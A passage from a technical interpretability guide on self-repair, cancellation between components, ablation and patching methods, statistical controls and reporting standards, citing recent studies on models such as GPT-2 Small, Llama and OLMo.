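The softmax in an attention head creates another interaction, because lowering one position's score raises the weights of the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head writes 1 by putting weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Excluding either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the head still writes 1, but excluding both brings the output to 0.

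They also show why gradients miss these positions. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the change in the output $z$ per unit of weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

Each term in the gradient with respect to a head's attention scores contains a difference between the content at two positions, so the gradient is zero when all the attended positions carry the same content. If the head attends equally to two such positions, splitting its write by source position credits each with half, while ablating them one at a time credits neither, because the attention shifts to the position that remains.

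Edin and colleagues compare this to two soldiers who both shoot a prisoner. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so if only one soldier is held back at a time, the prisoner still dies and neither soldier appears responsible.

Gradients also fail when attention is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one position. *AtP* (2024), which estimates patching effects from gradients, therefore recomputes the softmax exactly when it patches a head's queries or keys.

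### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair in MLPs to erasure neurons, which write in the opposite direction to what an earlier component wrote. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The patching experiment on GELU-4L showed the same dependence in attention heads.

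The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, so the largest change among them will often seem important even if most of the layer's response comes from other neurons. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer change slightly and that their effects partly offset one another.

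### Repair or standing opposition

The canceller in the example follows the same rule whether or not the writer is present. The word "repair" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that later components detect damage and respond to it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether real components follow such a fixed rule. They asked four instruction-tuned models to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they set each one's activation to

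$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta ,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation from the other statement.

At each dose, they measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. They had selected these directions, most of them from single neurons or attention heads, because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a line with a reliably nonzero slope:

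$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

The slope was negative for 52 directions, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit, and that the line fails at more extreme doses, where the response levels off.

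This helps to explain why different ablations give different amounts of repair. Setting a neuron's activation to $v$ gives a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. If the activation is 5 on the current statement and 3 on the other, setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as a full swap. A zero ablation could therefore appear to trigger much more repair than a swap, even if the slope is fixed and the same for both.

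Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the response in three prominent counterweights. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because swapping an activation need not shrink the residual stream as deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not apply to deletion.

They also claim that apparent self-repair is simply the release of existing opposition. Their main evidence comes from one task and from directions with readable vocabulary. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification also follow the law, all with negative slopes.

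Other studies of this circuit have mixed results. The circuit has three name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This contribution grew as they removed more name movers, as expected from a standing slope.

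Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined the backups individually. Three of the four that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup hurt performance in the intact model (−0.36) but helped once the name movers were gone (+0.24). Self-repair thus seems to cover several kinds of relationship between components.

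### Correction between adjacent layers

Layers also oppose each other when nothing is ablated. Patrawala and colleagues found that the cosine between adjacent layers' contributions averages about −0.2 in the five model families where layers partly reverse each other. To test whether the later layer reacts to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution in the later layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. As they increased it, the cosine between the two layers' contributions became more negative, roughly in proportion.

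When the earlier contribution was removed completely, the later layer sometimes wrote in the direction that contribution had taken. A layer that only cancelled the earlier contribution would write nothing in that case, so modelling this response requires a separate constant, like $\text{own}_r$ in the equation above. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings put the model in states that do not occur in normal use.

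The average cosine hides differences in how the later layer treats different directions. The layer's response to small changes can be approximated by a matrix, and only the symmetric part of that matrix acts along the direction of the change. An eigenvalue of −1 in the symmetric part means that the layer fully removes anything added along that eigenvector, and 0 means that it leaves the addition alone. Among the fifty eigenvectors that captured most of the earlier layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5 for layer pairs with correction, and around 0 for pairs without it.

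If a feature lies along a direction with an eigenvalue of −1, the ledger might show +6 in one layer and −6 in the next, even though ablating the first write would change almost nothing later on. But the fifty directions capture only a little over 15% of the earlier contribution's variance, so we can conclude little about the rest. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they have not tested this.

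### How the choice of inputs changes the interaction

As in the gating tests, activation patching can go from a comparison input into the normal run or the other way round. With $Y(a)$ for the output on the normal input, $Y(a')$ for the output on the comparison input, and $M$ for the component's activation, the two effects differ by

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') .$$

In the threshold case, removing one input from the normal run causes a drop of 3, but adding one to an empty run causes no gain, so this interaction is 3. For the writer and canceller, removing and adding give the same effect, so the interaction is zero. This interaction compares a component with everything that bypasses it, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it is zero when the output depends linearly on the stream after that component. A researcher has to intervene on both the writer and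 the canceller to detect the dependence between them.

Their proof also bounds the interaction by the product of three quantities: how much the component's write changes between the two inputs, how much the rest of the residual stream changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Closely matched inputs therefore keep the interaction small. In GPT-2 Small, patching in either direction gave almost the same ranking of heads (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained no repeated name.

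With the second kind of comparison prompt, head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, had an effect of +2.575 in one direction and only +0.294 in the other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also lists it among the heads that single-head patching nearly misses.

Comparing closely matched prompts can also hide components. Some heads in this circuit detect repeated names, and if the prompts differ only by swapping the two names, both still contain a repeated name. A ranking based on that comparison would place all four induction heads outside the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit.

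Not every connection is strongly interactive. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested the link between the name movers and the heads that steer them away from one of the names. Fixing the name mover's output changed the measured effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the main remedies to the two worked cases. Signed numbers other than the Shapley values are changes in the result.

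| Remedy | Writer and canceller | Threshold unit | Main assumption or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention patterns and normalisation scales | Removing the writer still gives −0.6 | Removing either input still gives −3 | The frozen parts do not carry the effect of interest |
| Patch a single path | −6 directly, +5.4 through the canceller | −3 for either input | The researcher knows which path to test |
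| Ablate jointly | −0.6 for both, against +4.8 from adding the separate effects | −3 for both, against −6 | The researcher knows which group to remove |
| Grade the intervention | −0.1 per unit of the writer removed | Output falls until one input reaches 1, then stays at 0 | Intermediate values resemble natural ones |
| Shapley values | +3.3 and −2.7 | +1.5 each | Every combination of components has to run, or a large sample |

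Freezing normalisation scales and attention patterns removes two sources of interaction, though neither source is involved in the two worked cases. Freezing the scales helps rule out a passive change of scale. When Gong and colleagues did this during ablation, their method separated backup heads from other heads better, with an AUROC of 0.983 instead of 0.941. Freezing attention patterns is riskier. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small changes where it attends based on the current prediction, and freezing its pattern would hide that response.

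Patching a single path separates what a component writes directly from what other components do in response. In the first example, it recovers the writer's score of 6 because the canceller still reads the original stream. The measurement therefore mixes two runs and does not show how the model would behave without the writer. Rushing and Nanda suggest this kind of patching as a way to keep the rest of the model closer to its normal state.

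Joint ablation can reveal a backup that has no effect in the intact model. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin between the correct and the competing name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well reduced the margin by 1.9 times the sum of all the heads' individual effects. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. By contrast, in Wang's experiments on in-context learning, the effect of removing writers and cancellers together was close to the sum of their separate effects.

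Testing every pair is rarely practical, because a ledger with 330 heads and MLPs has 54,285 pairs, before counting larger groups. Gong and colleagues avoid most of these tests by starting with a group of components the researcher already suspects. They ablate every other candidate once with the group present and once without it, then rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This found the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC dropped to about 0.40, so the result depends on choosing the right group.

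Removing more components can do less harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 logits to the lead when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

Graded interventions can distinguish the two worked cases, since one gives a straight line and the other a line with a kink. A single ablation gives only one point, so it cannot show the difference. The extra runs are most informative within the range of naturally occurring activations, because the lines fitted by Ahmad and colleagues no longer held beyond it.

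Shapley values always add up to the total, so they suited the two-factor split of the normalised projection. With many components, exact values require a run for every subset, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling. Averaging over subsets also hides how the components depend on one another. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of robot-control models to their inputs, therefore reports interactions separately. It uses the same four-term difference as the writer and canceller example, averaged over subsets of the other inputs.

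## Carrying out a diagnosis, with controls and a mixed case

A researcher can do most of a diagnosis on activations stored from ordinary runs. Interventions need new runs and a specific component to patch, so they come last:

1. Compare the raw projection with the normalised projection at both depths. This takes two dot products and two norms. If the raw projection has not moved, there is no net loss along the direction to explain.
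2. Add up the writes along the old direction. The ledger shows which components moved the raw projection, and its closing check exposes coding errors before they affect later steps.
3. Re-estimate the direction at the later depth and test it on held-out inputs. This shows whether the information has gone or has only left its old direction.
4. Compare inputs on which the feature survives with inputs on which it fades. A withheld write shows up only here.
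5. Intervene on the few components that the earlier steps picked out.

The closing check has to reject totals that are too large as well as too small. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson found that code that skips the output normalisation in OLMo models overstates each head's write about threefold. A check that only required the terms to recover at least 90% of the change would miss that error.

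| Mechanism | Signature | What can imitate it | Control | Confirming intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | The raw projection holds while the normalised one falls | A norm spike at another token, mixed in by averaging | Norm and projection from the same token | Raise the projection to its earlier share of the stream; later components should respond again |
| Cancellation | Negative scores that grow with the feature | A constant push, a rotation, or a response to the same words | Baseline inputs for the push, a new probe for the rotation; only the intervention excludes the shared words | Remove the feature from the component's input; the negative write should shrink |
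| Rotation | The old probe fails at the later depth and a new one works | An overfitted probe, a noisy direction, or a copy present from the start | Held-out inputs, split-half agreement, and the early projection onto the new direction | Remove the old direction from the input of the new direction's writer; its write should vanish |
| Gating | A usual writer's score is near zero on the faded inputs | Inputs that lack the property, or a cancellation at the position the head reads | Labels that do not come from the probe, and a ledger at the source position | Insert the writer's output from a surviving input; the feature should return |

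### Whether the direction is reproducible

Every test in the table depends on $u$, so the split-half check is a good first step. It computes the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the examples.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, did this for sentiment in four models. They kept all examples on a given topic in the same half, because topics shared between halves would inflate the agreement. Agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance, so a working probe does not guarantee a stable direction.

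High agreement can also be misleading. At one layer, the two halves agreed at 0.94, but the sentiment direction was almost identical to the direction separating long sentences from short ones.

The difference of class means was more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 of their comparisons. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found the same in Llama-3.3-70B, where the mean difference agreed at 0.82 across halves of the data and a regularised alternative at 0.29. The lower reproducibility of probe weights is a problem for a diagnosis because those weights define the drop to be explained. One remedy is to compute the ledger twice, once with the direction from each half. If a head scores −5 in one ledger and −1 in the other, its score is weak evidence about the feature.

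An unstable direction can also look like a rotation. If the halves agree at $r$ at both depths and the errors are independent, two full-sample estimates of an unchanged direction have an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{2r}{1+r} .$$

In the running example, the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.3. Noise alone would produce this cosine if the agreement $r$ were about 0.18, which is within the range for Yoruba. An $r$ near the 0.97 that Henry measured would rule out noise as the only explanation.

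### How large a score arises by chance

If a component writes a vector of norm $n$ in a random direction of a $d$-dimensional stream, the vector's projection onto $u$ has a standard deviation of $n/\sqrt{d}$. For a norm of 20 and a width of 4,096, that is 20/64, or about 0.31. If the writes in the running example had norm 20 at this width, head 1's −5 would be 16 standard deviations from zero, MLP 1's −2 would be more than 6, and head 2's +1 would be about 3.

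Testing many components requires a stricter threshold. In a model with 1,024 heads, a 5% test flags about 51 heads by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold to about 4.1 standard deviations, or a score of 1.3. Head 1 and MLP 1 would pass in a search that large, but head 2 would not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected tests found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper repeats the mistake on a language model with random weights and finds nominally significant correlations between its activations and the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations. But a probe also beat chance on the random model, which the correction doesn't address, so results have to be compared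 with those from the same analysis on a randomised network.

The figure of 0.31 assumes that writes are equally likely to point in any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, but real activations are far more concentrated. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that, in four models, activations at the control token just before the model's reply effectively span between 9 and 15 dimensions. If a write of norm 20 and the direction $u$ both lay in a 15-dimensional space, the standard deviation would be $20/\sqrt{15}$, or about 5.2, and a score of −5 would be unremarkable.

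Drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations allows for this, but it can fail in the opposite way. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance at content tokens. Nearly all the random directions lined up with it, and the 95th percentile of the cosine between them was 0.995, so no real direction could have stood out. Reblitz-Richardson recommends standardising each coordinate before estimating the directions and the covariance. Testing a known positive case the same way also helps. At OLMo's control token, directions known to carry moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random threshold of 0.56, so a low score at that position can't show that a feature is absent.

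Covariance-matched directions test whether any typical direction would give the same result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that shuffling the labels and refitting tests whether the fitting procedure would give that result without the feature. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a related method that randomly flips the sign of each example pair's difference before averaging. This method uses the same examples and estimator, but the resulting direction can still partly align with the real one, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

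### Controls for interventions

The most common control for removing a feature is removing a random direction, but this is often too weak a test because it removes much less of the stream. In a stream of norm 40 and width 4,096, a random direction typically carries about 0.6 units, compared with 8 along $u$ in the running example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own control, which matched the number of dimensions removed but not their share of the stream.

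Henry's experiments show how a random-direction control can distort a comparison. Removing a concept's direction cut the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction cut it by 0.07%. The second figure is close to $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width, so the ratio between the two figures would roughly double in a model twice as wide, even if the concept mattered no more there.

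Other meaningful directions make a stronger control than random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors of equal length to the stream. In Llama, the steering vector for the target task had an effect of 0.82, and no other direction tested exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, a random direction had an effect of 0.18, but another structured direction reached 0.61. With only the random control, the Qwen steering vector would have looked more specific than it was.

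The size of an intervention can matter more than its content. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, a type of recurrent layer. They replaced each block's output with its average, which adds a vector $\Delta$ to the stream. As a control, they instead added $\Delta$ with its coordinates shuffled, so the disturbance had the same size and location but no relation to what the block had computed.

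In the smallest model, ablating the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled ablation lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the 90% interval for the difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the margin of 0.10 set before the full runs. The test can detect content where it matters, since in DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one.

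One shuffle isn't enough. For one block in another model, the difference was 1.65 points with a single shuffle and 0.32 with ten. Shuffling can also move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Flipping signs at random avoids this problem but leaves about half the coordinates unchanged, so Kousar and Zia use it as a second check.

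For a claim about a group of heads, the natural control is a random group with the same number of heads in each layer. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared such groups with 12 selected sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model. When they forced the heads to attend to one part of an image, none of the selected sets stood out. The scores of single random groups ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a study that used only one as its control could have reached almost any conclusion. Blocking the heads from attending to the image was more informative, because it lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12 for two of the selected sets and had almost no effect for 250 random groups.

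An intervention also needs an outcome that can still change measurably. Reblitz-Richardson found that when the outcome was already at its ceiling, the effects of patches were erratic in sign, which is easy to mistake for a broken patch or a complicated mechanism.

### From a shortlist to a test

If $b$ of $R$ random draws score at least as high as the real component or group, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which isn't significant after correcting for 12 settings. With 250 draws, the minimum is 0.004, and multiplying by 12 gives 0.048, the corrected value that Kadir and Sonntag report for their two strongest sets. Testing 1,024 heads separately with the same correction would take 20,479 draws per head to reach 0.05.

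Shortlisting heads on one set of inputs and testing only those takes less compute. With 12 heads on the list, 239 draws per head are enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits the shortlisting stage because it limits the expected share of false positives among the heads it flags, and a few false positives do little harm at that stage.

The second stage needs new inputs, with each head's role fixed beforehand, as in Wang's experiments. Even if none of 1,024 heads had any effect and their scores varied only by sampling, the lowest score would typically be about 3.2 standard errors below zero. That head's expected score on new inputs would be zero.

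### A mixed verdict on the running example

In the running example, head 1 changes the projection by −5, MLP 1 by −2 and head 2 by +1. The norm has also doubled, and the projection onto the re-estimated direction is 7.3, mostly because of head 3.

Suppose that on inputs where the feature survives, the positive scores are the same and only the negative scores are smaller in magnitude. Then neither a missing write nor gating contributes to the feature's disappearance.

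Next we patch the feature out of head 1's input, and the head's write changes from −5 to −1. So 4 units of the removal depend on the feature, and the remaining unit is a constant push. The same push should appear on the baseline inputs. The projection there is 0 at both depths, so another component must write +1 to balance head 1's −1. If that component is head 2, its +1 in the ledger offsets head 1's constant push rather than supporting the feature.

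The patch needs its own control. It removed 8 units along $u$ from head 1's input, so we remove 8 units along other feature directions, one at a time, and record how far the write moves. If none of 250 such removals moves the write by 4 units or more, the p-value is 0.004.

With the two pushes out of the way, the midpoint formula divides the fall in the normalised projection, from 0.20 to 0.025, as follows.

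| Source | Change in normalised projection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, removal that depends on the feature | −0.075 | 43% |
| MLP 1, negative write | −0.0375 | 21% |
| Growth of the norm | −0.0625 | 36% |
| Total | −0.175 | 100% |

This explains why the old probe stopped working, but the information is still in the stream. Head 1 and probably MLP 1 cancelled the feature along its old direction, head 3 wrote the same information along a new one, and the growing norm weakened both readings, so the diagnosis is mixed. An engineer who diagnosed only cancellation would go back to an earlier layer, when retraining the probe at this one would be enough. If they diagnosed only rotation, they would miss that the new reading is only 0.09 of the stream's norm, less than half the original share, so a threshold carried over from the earlier depth could fail.

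MLP 1's share is provisional because we have not patched its input. MLP 1's output may also depend on what head 1 wrote. If so, the combined effect of the two patches may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

Several findings would change the verdict.

| Finding | Revised verdict |
|---|---|
| Head 1 still writes −5 after the patch | Its write does not depend on $u$, so it may be a constant push or a response to the same words |
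| The new probe fails on held-out inputs | There is no evidence of rotation, and a monitor should read an earlier layer |
| The early stream already projects 7 onto the new part of the direction | A second copy survived, and no component moved the feature |
| Head 3 still writes +6 after we remove $u$ from the whole stream | Head 3 probably recomputed the feature or read it along another direction |
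| Head 2 writes +5 on inputs where the feature survives | Gating accounts for 4 units of the difference from those inputs |
| The norm at the probed token is 40 at both depths | There is no attenuation, and the normalised projection falls only to 0.05 |

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining, how uncertain the answer is, which null models they tested, how far the claim extends and which alternatives remain open. For a vanished feature, stating what is being explained includes giving the model checkpoint, the two depths, the token position and the source of $u$, with its split-half agreement. The token position is easy to leave out but can matter a great deal. When Kadir and Sonntag changed only the token positions from which they measured attention, the two top-100 lists of heads shared a median of 49 heads, compared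 with 96 to 99 for lists from two halves of the same data.

The ledger should list every component with its sign and baseline score, and give the error in the closing check. If it lists only the strongest heads, a reader can't tell how many others the researcher tested or whether the omitted terms offset the listed ones. For each control, the report should give the number of draws and the mean and spread of their scores. For each intervention, it should give the size of the change, the replacement value and whether the researcher used the same inputs to choose the component. The report should also include patches that had no effect.

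Releasing the scores for each input lets a reader repeat the sums, slopes and corrections without running the model. For 330 components and 500 inputs, the scores are 165,000 numbers and take up less than a megabyte.
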